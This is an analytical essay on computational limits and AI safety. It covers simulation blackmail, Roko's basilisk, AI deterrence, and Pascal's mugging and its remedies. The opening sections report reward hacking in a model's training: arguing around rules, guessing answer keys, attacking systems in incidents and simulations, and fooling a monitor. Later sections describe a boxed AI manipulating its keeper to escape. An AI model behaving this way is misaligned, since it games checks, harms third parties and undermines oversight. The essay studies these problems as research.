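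Tight limits on computation can make some of these problems worse. An unbounded agent might cheat because cheating scores higher, but it could also solve any solvable task honestly. A bounded agent also has reason to cheat because cheating often takes less computation.

Anthropic found mild examples in the training of Mythos 5. Its classifier flagged roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes because the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check whether it had followed the rule. In another 16%, it guessed what the answer key contained. The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that training was directly rewarding this behaviour.

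Reward hacking can also lead to more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack in the simulation, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards attacked in 38% of runs.

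Developers can train against this by including impossible tasks and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic removed some early tasks of this kind from Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, but now considers the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, a version given more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

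Overseers also face limits. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A second search covered 481 million, which would take one person about 4,000 years to read at one minute per transcript and 2,000 hours a year. Anthropic instead used a quick filter to select 9.2 million transcripts and had Claude review those. Staff could not check every judgement the AI graders made.

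An automated monitor can also repeat the mistakes of the model it watches. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Newer monitors that can halt a run in progress reliably caught the same behaviour.

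More computing power would let overseers review more transcripts in greater depth. Oversight might not become easier overall, because Anthropic expects that more capable models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave better during the test.

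## Blackmail by simulation

An AI that suspects it is being tested may try to please whoever it thinks is running the test, and someone could exploit that suspicion. A *simulator* is an agent that runs a copy of another agent together with the inputs that agent receives. In blackmail by simulation, the simulator rewards or punishes copies of its victim for what they do. The victim cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, so it does what the simulator wants. The energy needed ranges from less than the Sun emits in a microsecond to more than the universe contains, depending on how much of the victim's world the simulator has to copy.

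### Five versions of the threat

In a thought experiment Stuart Armstrong posted in 2010, an AI locked in a box can communicate with its keeper, Dave, only by text. It threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. When Dave says he doesn't care, the AI adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture only the ones that refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

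According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a forum user called Roko suggested in July 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would bring in donations and so help create the AI. Roko meant this as a reason not to build an AI with that kind of goal. His argument doesn't need victims to be unsure whether they are copies, though to punish anyone who had already died, the AI would have to simulate them.

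Rolf Nelson had proposed in 2007 that people use the same kind of threat against a rogue AI. They would publicly promise that if they built a friendly AI, they would have it create a copy of the rogue AI they might have built instead and give the copy the same observations. If the copy tried to wipe out humanity, they would switch it off. If it spared people, they would let it pursue its goal. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure it wasn't the copy, so it might spare people. Nelson calls this AI deterrence on his blog, whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

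*Anthropic capture* does not require a promise. An EA Forum entry takes the term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defines it as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to earn its simulators' rewards. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's place among observers, not to the company.) The idea goes back to a footnote in Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), which suggests that even a civilisation that isn't simulated might behave ethically, because it could not rule out simulators who reward good conduct.

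Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an attack by a superintelligence that cannot contact its victim. Suppose developers build an AI to do what its programmers want, and define the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. The distant superintelligence runs many copies of AIs like this one and supplies their keystrokes itself. The original AI works out that this is probably happening and concludes that it is probably one of the copies, so it mistakes the superintelligence's wishes for its programmers' wishes. The attack requires no threat and can work even if the AI is sincerely trying to obey.

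In its fullest form, the blackmail has five premises:

1. The simulator can afford to run the copies.
2. The victim cannot tell the copies apart from itself.
3. The victim thinks it is equally likely to be any one of them.
4. The victim knows enough about the simulator to predict what it will do.
5. Yielding gets the victim a better result than refusing.

### What the copies cost

*Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the computation needed to simulate every human mind that has ever existed. One estimate, based on the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, suggests that a brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, suggests 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. For 100 billion people who each live 50 years, Bostrom gives a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, although his inputs come to about ten times more.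 He also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second using only known mechanisms. Even at the corrected high estimate, it could simulate all those minds in about 15 microseconds.

Copying an AI is easier than copying humanity. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and repeating a training run of 10²⁶ operations a million times would take 10³². At 10¹² operations per joule, a tenth of the efficiency that Forethought attributes to current chips, this requires 10²⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about a quarter of a microsecond. A simulator could use far less energy, because once it had one trained copy, it could duplicate the file and run only the moments before the decision.

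The first premise is therefore easy to satisfy for a civilisation that controls a star, but much harder for an AI in a data centre, where a gigawatt supply would take about 3,200 years to provide 10²⁰ joules.

Armstrong's boxed AI would have the same difficulty. At the same efficiency, a gigawatt machine performs 10²¹ operations per second. By Bostrom's estimates for the brain, it could simulate five minutes of Dave's life a million times in between 30 seconds and eight hours. Torturing a million copies for a thousand subjective years each would take between 100 and 100,000 years. If Dave switched the machine off after a minute of torture, each copy would have suffered for ten minutes at the low estimate and less than a second at the high one. The threat is credible only if Dave leaves the machine on, or if the AI might later escape and find more computing power.

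The AI would also need to know what is in Dave's brain. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* quotes an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, a year of uninterrupted conversation would give the AI about 300 million bits, while Dave has hundreds of trillions of synapses. More computing power cannot supply the missing information. The AI could perhaps simulate someone who only resembles Dave. Whether that would be enough depends on how people should count copies.

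### How much of the world the simulator has to include

These figures leave out the world around the minds. At 10²⁵ atoms per kilogram, Earth contains nearly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Programs that simulate molecules typically update every atom about once per 10⁻¹⁵ simulated seconds, so simulating one second of Earth would take around 10⁶⁵ updates, each requiring at least one operation.

| What the simulator runs | Operations | Sun's output needed at 10¹² operations per joule |
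|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of one person, a million times | 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁵ | Less than 10⁻¹³ seconds |
| One AI's training, a million times | 10³² | 0.3 microseconds |
| All human minds so far, by Bostrom's total | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 3 microseconds to 3 milliseconds |
| One second of Earth, atom by atom | 10⁶⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁸ years |

Better hardware would greatly reduce the last figure. At Landauer's minimum for 300 K, with one bit erasure per update, simulating one second of Earth would take 24 billion years of sunlight. A reversible machine that made one error in ten billion operations could reduce this to about 80 years. But all these figures treat atoms as tiny balls, while real atoms obey quantum mechanics. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* mentions a result by Ringel and Kovrizhin that simulating a few hundred electrons on an ordinary computer would require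 a memory with more atoms than the universe contains. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, answers that simulators could use quantum computers.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that simulating our world is impossible for anyone who lives under the same physics. He uses the Bekenstein bound to find the most information that a region could hold, then charges Landauer's minimum for each bit at 2.7 K. He considers three cases:

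- **The visible universe in full detail.** This takes 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits and 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules, over 10³⁰ times all the energy that the universe contains.
- **Earth in full detail.** This takes 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits and about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules, roughly what 140,000 Suns would yield if all their mass became energy. The simulator would have to spend about as much again at every time step.
- **Earth in just enough detail to agree with experiments.** Detectors have recorded neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and such particles can pass right through the planet. Vazza takes this to mean that the simulation must resolve distances of 10⁻²³ metres everywhere inside Earth. Storing the data would take only two minutes of the Sun's output. But the time steps would be so short that a computer made from a black hole would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second.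 (Vazza gives 14 million years for the lower figure, which seems to be a slip in converting from seconds.)

Vazza's first two cases assume the most information that physics permits, which is far more than ordinary matter holds. His figure for Earth is about 10²⁵ times what one bit per atom would give. He acknowledges that fewer bits may be enough to describe a system, and cites his own finding that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits capture how galaxies cluster on the largest scales. But he doubts that shorter descriptions could reduce his totals by several orders of magnitude, because a simulation without errors has to include the small scales too.

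The third case depends on treating all of Earth's interior alike. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a simulator could safely leave out the microscopic structure of the planet's interior and fill in other small details only when someone looked at them. In a later FAQ, he says Vazza misses the point. On this account, a simulator would not have to track a neutrino through 12,000 kilometres of rock, because it could write a plausible reading into the detector's data.

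Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar reply in a commentary on the paper, which they summarise in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They report that Vazza briefly considers simulating only people's experiences, but says that keeping many people's experiments consistent would soon take as much computation as simulating the planet. They object that he merely asserts this. Consistency probably does require some extra computation, since thousands of scientists compare their results. But a blackmailer needs to deceive only one victim, and an AI that receives only text can check only that text for inconsistencies.

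Another objection relies on *computational irreducibility*, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can find without running every step. If Earth's history is such a process, a distant simulator can learn exactly which AI people will build only by running the whole history in detail, from a starting point it does not know. That would be a serious obstacle to copying one particular AI, but the simulator needs only AIs that the victim cannot distinguish from itself, and it can invent a history for them.

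The simulator does not have to guess random details correctly. Suppose the victim remembers the results of 400 coin tosses. There are more than 10¹²⁰ possible sequences, too many for any simulator in our universe to run. But the original and each copy were equally likely to see any given sequence, so the victim cannot use its own sequence to work out whether it is the original or a copy.

Some physicists have tried to rule out simulations of the universe. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no program can derive, so our universe cannot be a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this limits what people can prove about the universe, not what a computer can run. A simulation would be impossible only if getting from one moment to the next required solving an uncomputable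 problem, and nobody has found a physical process that does this. Even if the original argument were right about the universe, it would not protect an AI that is itself a program, because a computer could still run a copy of it.

### What the victim can check

The copy's world needs enough detail to pass whatever checks the victim can make. Bostrom argues that a simulator can leave out small details, with computers as the main exception. People build computers to produce results that they can verify independently, so a simulator may have to reproduce the machines down to individual logic gates.

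A victim could use this to increase the computation needed to copy it. Suppose an AI spends a year running a gigawatt data centre on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. At 10¹³ operations per joule, that is about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Running a million copies that do the same would take 3 × 10³⁵ operations, over 3,000 times as many as repeating the training. But even at 10¹² operations per joule, the Sun would supply the energy in less than a millisecond.

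The simulator might not have to calculate the answers that a victim checks. Bostrom suggests that simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and try again. A copy might then remember checking an answer that nobody ever calculated. No test that the victim runs can be conclusive if the simulator controls the victim's memory.

Current AI systems can make this mistake even when no simulator is involved. In one of the 2026 hacking incidents, Claude Mythos 5 treated real computers as part of a simulated internet despite a great deal of evidence that they were real. This counts against anthropic capture, because believing its surroundings were fake did not make the model careful. An AI that doubts its surroundings are real will behave well only if it also believes that whoever runs the simulation cares what it does.

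### Whether to count copies equally

Elga's argument about Dr. Evil covers duplicates with identical experiences. Bostrom extends it to minds with different experiences, as long as the differences don't show which minds are simulated. Suppose a fraction x of the population has a gene with no noticeable effects. Anyone who hasn't been tested should put their chance of having it at x, even though everyone's life is different. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to being in a simulation. He adds that if everyone bet on belonging to the larger group, most would win.

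If this is right, the boxed AI might not need an exact copy of Dave. A million people who resemble him and are all talking to boxed AIs would be enough.

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) considers an alternative in which each mind counts in proportion to the energy used to run it. A simulated mind that used a millionth of a brain's energy would count for a millionth as much as a person, but a billion such minds would still outweigh one person by a thousand to one.

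Applied to AI, this rule would stop a simulator from gaining influence through better chips. To make its victim 99.9% sure of being a copy, the simulator would have to spend about 1,000 times as much energy as the original uses, however efficient its hardware. If the original is a 10²⁶-operation training run on chips that perform 10¹³ operations per joule, the simulator would need 10¹⁶ joules, or about 2.8 million megawatt-hours. That would be a large expense for a company but almost nothing for a civilisation that could use a star's energy.

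Paul Christiano raises a different objection in the comments on Arbital's page. He thinks an AI that gives equal weight to every possible copy of itself has failed to learn something important. If it keeps expecting to find itself in a simulation and keeps being wrong, it should conclude after the hundredth time that it isn't in one. He points out that AIXI would not have to count copies equally, because its mixture includes predictors that reject the simulation argument, some of them quite simple.

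His point can be put in terms of the universal prior. Suppose an AI is 99.9999% sure that it is a copy and that its keystrokes are about to change. If they don't change, the AI has assigned a probability of one in a million to what actually happened. A rival predictor that expected no change then gains about 20 bits relative to the rule that counts copies equally. After five such failures, the rival could overcome a 100-bit disadvantage. Copies whose keystrokes did change would learn the opposite lesson, but people on Earth are not relying on those copies.

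This limits the number of mistakes but does not make each one harmless. Christiano says designers must still ensure that a few errors cannot do serious damage, which he considers a very hard constraint. The errors could occur in all of an AI's prediction systems at once and last until a person intervened.

A commenter on the same page questions whether the AI would be making a mistake. Simulating an early AI would take very few resources, the commenter argues, so a distant superintelligence might run millions of copies. The AI would then be right to believe that the copies exist, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not help. Christiano answers that calling such beliefs true or false presupposes too much philosophy. The physical figures support the claim that copies take few resources, but they do not determine how much weight the victim should give to each one.

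### Bluffs that a bounded victim cannot check

A blackmailer would usually prefer to make the victim believe in the simulated copies without running them. LessWrong's account of the basilisk gives this as a central reason why Roko's argument fails. Once the future AI exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them uses resources without changing what they did. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore not punish them.

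Logical decision theory complicates this answer. Suppose Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code exactly. If his code will make him punish her unless she leaves him money, she can work that out in advance. Bob's policy then affects what Alice does, so he may have a reason to carry it out. But if Alice can only guess at his code, her guess will be the same whether or not he follows through, so he gains nothing by punishing her. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried.

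Physical limits help the victim, because an agent cannot run an exact simulation of a mind larger than itself. It might be able to prove something about a larger mind without running it, as people prove things about large programs, but it would still need to know that mind's program. A victim with no contact with the simulator has no way to get a copy of the simulator's program.

Nelson ran into the same problem when he tried to make his proposal precise. In his example, a version of AIXItl is about to take over the world. Suppose that sparing people would reduce its expected reward by a thousandth, and that a friendly AI has promised to cut off all reward from any copy that does not spare them. AIXItl does better by sparing people if it assigns a probability of more than 1 in 1,000 to being a copy. Each extra bit in a program halves the program's weight, so the threat can work as long as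 the program in which AIXItl is a copy is no more than about ten bits longer than the one in which it is not.

The blackmail works only if AIXItl can predict what the friendly AI will do. Nelson's version assigns zero reward forever to any situation it cannot compute, so it would ignore a simulator too complicated for it to understand. If its rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, zero would be the highest possible reward, and it would seek such situations out. A small design choice, such as the reward range, can therefore determine whether a bounded agent ignores simulators it does not understand or is strongly attracted to them.

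Nelson lists other ways deterrence could fail. The rogue AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations. Its creators might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or its goals might concern only things outside any simulation. It might also make many copies of itself. He thinks the proposal has a small but not negligible chance of working and may be worth trying as a last line of defence.

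A victim that lacks the computation to verify a threat can still believe it. Arbital emphasises that the immediate harm in its case comes from the AI's own model of distant superintelligences. If that model is wrong, the AI could betray its programmers for a simulator that does not exist, and the attack would have taken no computation. An AI too weak to imagine such a simulator is safe from this attack, as is one careful enough to demand evidence. An AI that can follow the argument but judges it poorly seems the most exposed.

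### Policies of refusing threats

Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender. Nelson guesses that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's position.

Dave has a similar choice. If he is a copy, his answer cannot release the AI, because only the original can open the box. If he reasons causally and cares only about himself, he will conclude that he is almost certainly a copy and agree to release the AI to avoid torture. But the copies reason exactly as he does, so he is in effect choosing an answer for all of them. If he would refuse, an AI that can simulate him accurately will learn this from the first copy. Making the threat would then only increase the chance that Dave switches it off.

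An AI that could copy Dave this well could instead rehearse the conversation with his copies a million times and use whatever words most often persuaded them to open the box. This would be simpler than blackmail and take the same computing power. It could work even if Dave did not care about copies, never wondered whether he was one, and refused to give in to threats.

Yudkowsky generally recommends ignoring all such blackmail while accepting exchanges that benefit both sides. When Roko posted his argument, Yudkowsky called this the obvious policy, though he admitted he could not yet prove it formally. One difficulty is telling a threat from an offer. Suppose an AI is torturing simulated people and offers to stop in return for something. Agreeing rewards blackmail if the AI started the torture to extract a concession, but could benefit both sides if the AI was doing it for its own reasons.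 The victim has to judge what the AI would have done if nobody ever agreed to such demands, which again requires knowing a lot about the AI.

Threats that take little energy are also harder to discourage. Suppose a simulator uses 10²⁰ joules to run its million copies, and a victim that yields hands over the Sun's output for the next billion years, about 1.2 × 10⁴³ joules. The simulator would gain more energy than it used if more than about one victim in 10²³ yielded. It has no reason to target victims it knows will refuse, but if it cannot tell who will refuse, it may threaten everybody and then carry out some of the threats against those who do.

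Both sides can also try to commit first. A rogue AI could alter itself to ignore threats before it looked at the outside world. Any later simulation of it would ignore threats too, so Nelson's promise would have no effect. But a blackmailer could also commit to punishing refusal whatever the victim had decided. If both did this, the blackmailer would waste its resources and the victim would suffer. Nobody has shown that a general rule avoids this outcome, but refusing at least takes almost no computation.

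Dave could instead promise that if he ever controls a friendly AI, it will run far more copies of him and reward the ones that refuse. If copies count equally, he would then expect a reward for refusing. The outcome would depend on who can run more copies, and a single boxed AI could probably run fewer than a civilisation with a galaxy's resources. People could in principle use the same method to reward an AI for behaving well.

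### Keeping distant minds out of an AI's reasoning

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* suggests designing early AIs not to think about alien civilisations or possible simulators at all. One reason is the risk of blackmail. Another is that an AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might in effect be running one, which could then take control from inside. A detailed enough model of a civilisation might also contain conscious beings who could suffer. The article argues that no known task requires an early AI to think about distant superintelligences, unless people intend it to act entirely on its own authority.

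The proposal may be difficult to carry out, because an AI that reasons about why nobody has seen aliens is already close to the forbidden subject. Today's language models have also been trained on text about simulation threats, so developers would have to stop them from using that information to reason about the threats in detail.

Christiano thinks it is futile to keep such ideas from a sophisticated AI if people can think of them. He also expects that an AI with enough computing power to model a dangerous mind will be thinking about how to think, so it will need to judge its own weaknesses in any case. He worries that if researchers raise strange dangers on weak grounds, people will stop listening when they warn of real ones.

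One reply defends the proposal in the case of a very capable AI designed to use only a fraction of its ability. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller than the AI and still dangerous, because it would have no such restraint. An agent's inability to exactly simulate a mind larger than itself therefore gives only limited protection.

Arbital also suggests avoiding any design in which an AI could cause a catastrophe just because of what it believes about its surroundings. The programmers could require a check that depends on something the AI directly senses, such as a physical switch. A distant superintelligence could not control what the AI believes about that signal, because the programmers can press the switch themselves.

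Another safeguard would rely on the large amount of computation needed to simulate a world in detail. Designers could define the AI's goal so that it counts only worlds that follow the known laws of physics in detail and will last for trillions of years. The simulator would then have to compute something closer to the atom-by-atom Earth, rather than just a text feed and a few invented readings.

However, such an AI would perform badly if it were in a simulation, because it would dismiss even overwhelming evidence of this as an extraordinary coincidence. A milder version would give unrealistic worlds a little weight instead of none. Either version would also weaken Nelson's deterrent and anthropic capture, because simulators would have little leverage over an AI that cares only about worlds that take too much computation to simulate. This includes people who run simulations to keep the AI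 in check.

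## Threats that claim more computation than our universe holds

The limits on computation depend on constants measured in our universe, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant. They apply to every agent in our universe, but a machine simulating our universe, or an agent in another one, may obey other laws. If a threat would take more than the 10¹²⁰ operations available in the observable universe so far, that shows only that nobody in our universe could carry it out.

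### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The name comes from Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs everything on Earth, though the mugger's number is finite.

One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the power, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7.6 trillion 3s. A tower of only four 3s has about 3.6 trillion digits, while 10¹²⁰ has 121. The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, belongs to a sequence that starts with 3, where each later number is a tower of 3s as tall as the number before it. The third number in this sequence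 is 3↑↑↑3, and the mugger's number is at position 3↑↑↑3.

By Bostrom's estimates for the brain, simulating a 50-year life takes at least 10²³ operations, so our universe could have simulated at most about 10⁹⁷ lives. The universal prior can offset a threat of that size, because about 322 bits of description are enough to cancel 10⁹⁷ lives, and a full description of the mugger's home universe and motives would probably take more. But a short program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3, and the prior does not penalize long running times, so the threat can grow enormously while the hypothesis gets hardly any longer.

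### Why a physical cap does not remove the threat

Suppose an AI wants to minimise expected deaths. Let N be the number of people the mugger threatens, and let q be how much refusing him raises the probability that they die. Refusing then adds q × N expected deaths. If the AI is certain that our physics applies to everyone, q is zero for any N far above 10⁹⁷, and the AI can ignore him.

If the AI is very confident but not certain, q might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the mugger threatens as many people as a tower of four 3s, multiplying by q removes only 1,000 digits from a number with 3.6 trillion digits. The mugger can always name a larger N, and the AI's doubt about physics does not shrink to match. Limits on computing in our universe protect neither the AI nor the people who depend on it, because the mugger never has to simulate anybody and the AI needs only a few operations to multiply.

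A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* objected at the time that 3↑↑↑↑3 people would not fit into any region that one person could affect. The commenter added that this settles the matter only if our apparent physics is also the physics of the real world, which they thought was not a very reasonable assumption. Others replied that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths, which would make q zero. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would calculate the two probabilities with no bias toward making them equal, and that even a tiny difference would outweigh everything else.

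Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, gives a version with smaller numbers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promises. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal expects to gain 100 days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet. Physical limits don't rule out this offer, because simulating a brain for 10¹⁸ days would take 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ operations, which a planet-sized computer of the kind Bostrom considered could do in less than a hundredth of a second. Pascal could have refused by choosing a smaller probability, and Yudkowsky says that he would. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

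An agent that considers every computable world will think of such cases without a mugger, as de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. His agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and its utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit. The proof lists all programs and tracks the largest output among the first n. This maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often, while the probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility whose size is greater than one divided by their probability, so each contributes at least 1, positive or negative, to the expected utility. The sum doesn't converge, and the agent has no expected utilities to compare. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends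 the result to agents that act and observe over time. The result doesn't apply to AIXI, because its rewards have a maximum and it adds up a limited number of them.

### Penalising large claims

One remedy is to assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that require more computation. Yudkowsky considered this and called it a hack. Such a penalty would favour the belief that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

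The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty with a better rationale. Among N people, only a few can each control the fate of all the others. Someone who does not yet know which person she is should therefore put her chance of being one of those few at roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this a leverage penalty. A 1/N chance of saving N people saves one life in expectation, whatever N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

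Saving one expected life for five dollars is still a bargain, and there are infinitely many values of N to add up. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty, which should make the sum converge. The mugger might also threaten to torture one person for an immensely long time, and a penalty based on the number of people doesn't obviously apply to that threat. Yudkowsky suggests counting events instead of people.

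The main objection to the penalty is that no evidence could ever overcome it. If the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers, believing him would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. A person who takes in a megabit per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, gets at most about 10¹⁷ bits of evidence. The penalty would also require physicists to reject simple equations that explained every measurement of dark energy if those equations implied that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. An AI with this prior could never learn that the limits on computation were that much higher than we think.

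Ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty at the scale of the universe we observe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future might hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 100 billion people who have lived so far. He puts the prior chance of being one of those people at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets more than that by looking around a room on Earth.

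Yudkowsky also points out that the penalty need not stop someone from acting. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, paying him after it appears is worth a billion expected lives, even though the chance that he is honest remains almost zero. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious but has no better candidate. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but grants that penalties on large claims would still permit some long-shot gambles.

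### Bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities

A bounded utility function has a maximum and a minimum. For example, an AI could measure the badness of n deaths as n/(n + 10¹⁰), which never exceeds 1. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths then counts about one ten-billionth as much as one certain death. Bounding utility works whatever the laws of physics are in the mugger's universe. De Blanc's theorem also implies that if an agent of the kind he studies has a computable utility function, that function must be bounded for the agent's expected utilities to exist.

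The objection is that extra deaths near the limit hardly matter. With this formula, going from 10²⁰ deaths to 10³⁰ is only about as bad as the first death. When a commenter wrote that killing far more than 3↑↑↑↑3 puppies did not *feel* much worse, Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for insensitivity to scale. Raising the limit to avoid this problem makes the AI easier to mug, because an outcome a trillion times worse than losing five dollars can justify paying at odds of a trillion to one.

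Decision theorists still disagree about whether to allow unbounded utilities. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes methods for ranking gambles with no finite expected value, and develops one that gives them infinite values of different sizes. This method can compare these gambles, but any ordinary chance of an infinite reward still outweighs every finite good.

Another option is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) acknowledges that the choice of cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The result can also depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening but could happen in 100,000 equally likely ways, each way has a one in 10 million chance. An agent that ignored anything below one in a million would ignore the whole 1% if it considered each way separately.

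*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) offers a less arbitrary approach based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For an agent already very uncertain about how much value the world contains, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value dominate the safe choice, but a gamble does not if its advantage comes from a tiny enough chance of an extreme payoff. Tarsney's rule therefore does not require paying the mugger. It doesn't forbid paying either, since refusing gives a lower chance of the most extreme payoff and so cannot dominate.

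### Richer universes

If a simulator's physics can differ from ours, some people may see an opportunity as well as a threat. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018) starts from Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis, the view that every mathematical structure exists in the same way our universe does. Many of these structures would be universes with far more computing power than ours, and some would probably contain simulations of our universe. Dai suggests that our descendants could build a superintelligence to search for such universes by computation and work out how to influence them.

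It might escape from a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might also release it out of altruism, or because they wanted someone to talk to. Some universes might contain devices that solve the halting problem. If someone there asked such a device a question whose answer depended on our decisions, we could affect that universe without anyone simulating us step by step.

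Bostrom's simulation argument mostly concerns descendants who simulate their ancestors in a universe like ours. Dai's simulators can have vastly more resources, so someone who values each additional happy life equally might care more about the simulators' universe than about everything we can reach. An AI that accepted this reasoning too readily could sacrifice our world for a universe that does not exist. Dai is not sure whether his proposal is itself a Pascal's mugging, but he recommends working out the right answer before acting. He worries that no experiment could correct a mistake, and wants AI systems to improve at philosophy as quickly as at other things.

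An AI that takes the idea seriously has to decide how much weight to give each universe. It cannot give infinitely many universes the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. The universal prior could supply the weights, but it gives no weight to universes that no program can compute. A universe with unlimited computing power can have a very short program, so its size does not reduce its weight.

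In the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, Dai suggested also weighting each person by the information needed to find them within their universe. Everyone in a universe with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would then share that weight, so even 3↑↑↑↑3 people would count for no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in total. Yudkowsky asked whether putting a giant arrow in orbit that pointed at him would then make his life more valuable. Dai replied that the arrow would raise the value of everyone nearby by almost as much, so it might make little difference to people's choices, but he accepted that the proposal might be wrong. Yudkowsky later made sense of the leverage penalty in a similar way, by picturing each universe's share of reality as divided among everything in it.

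### Evidence about a simulator's physics

Measurements made inside a simulation reveal the rules that the simulator chose to run. A video game character might discover the game's top speed, but would not learn from it how much electricity the console uses. If a simulator with our physics and one with richer physics would produce the same laboratory results, those results don't change the relative odds of the two. A partial exception is an AI that somehow knew it was in an atom-by-atom simulation of Earth. Such a simulation would take an enormous amount of energy under our physics, so the AI would have reason to suspect that the simulator's physics was richer.

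Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that known physics makes the value at stake in any decision finite. They accept that a small credence in different physics could bring infinities back, but give reasons not to act on it. One is that advances in physics have more often tightened limits than removed them. Another is that the usual case for maximising expected value relies on gains and losses averaging out over many similar bets, whereas the question of which physical laws hold has only one answer.

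They also argue that a probability should not guide decisions if no possible evidence could make the claim believable. In their example, Robert assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to receiving $100 billion. Even evidence favoring the claim by 10⁵⁰ to 1, including bank statements and newspaper reports, would leave him almost certain that he hadn't received the money. They think it would be absurd for him to give up a guaranteed dollar for something he could never believe had happened.

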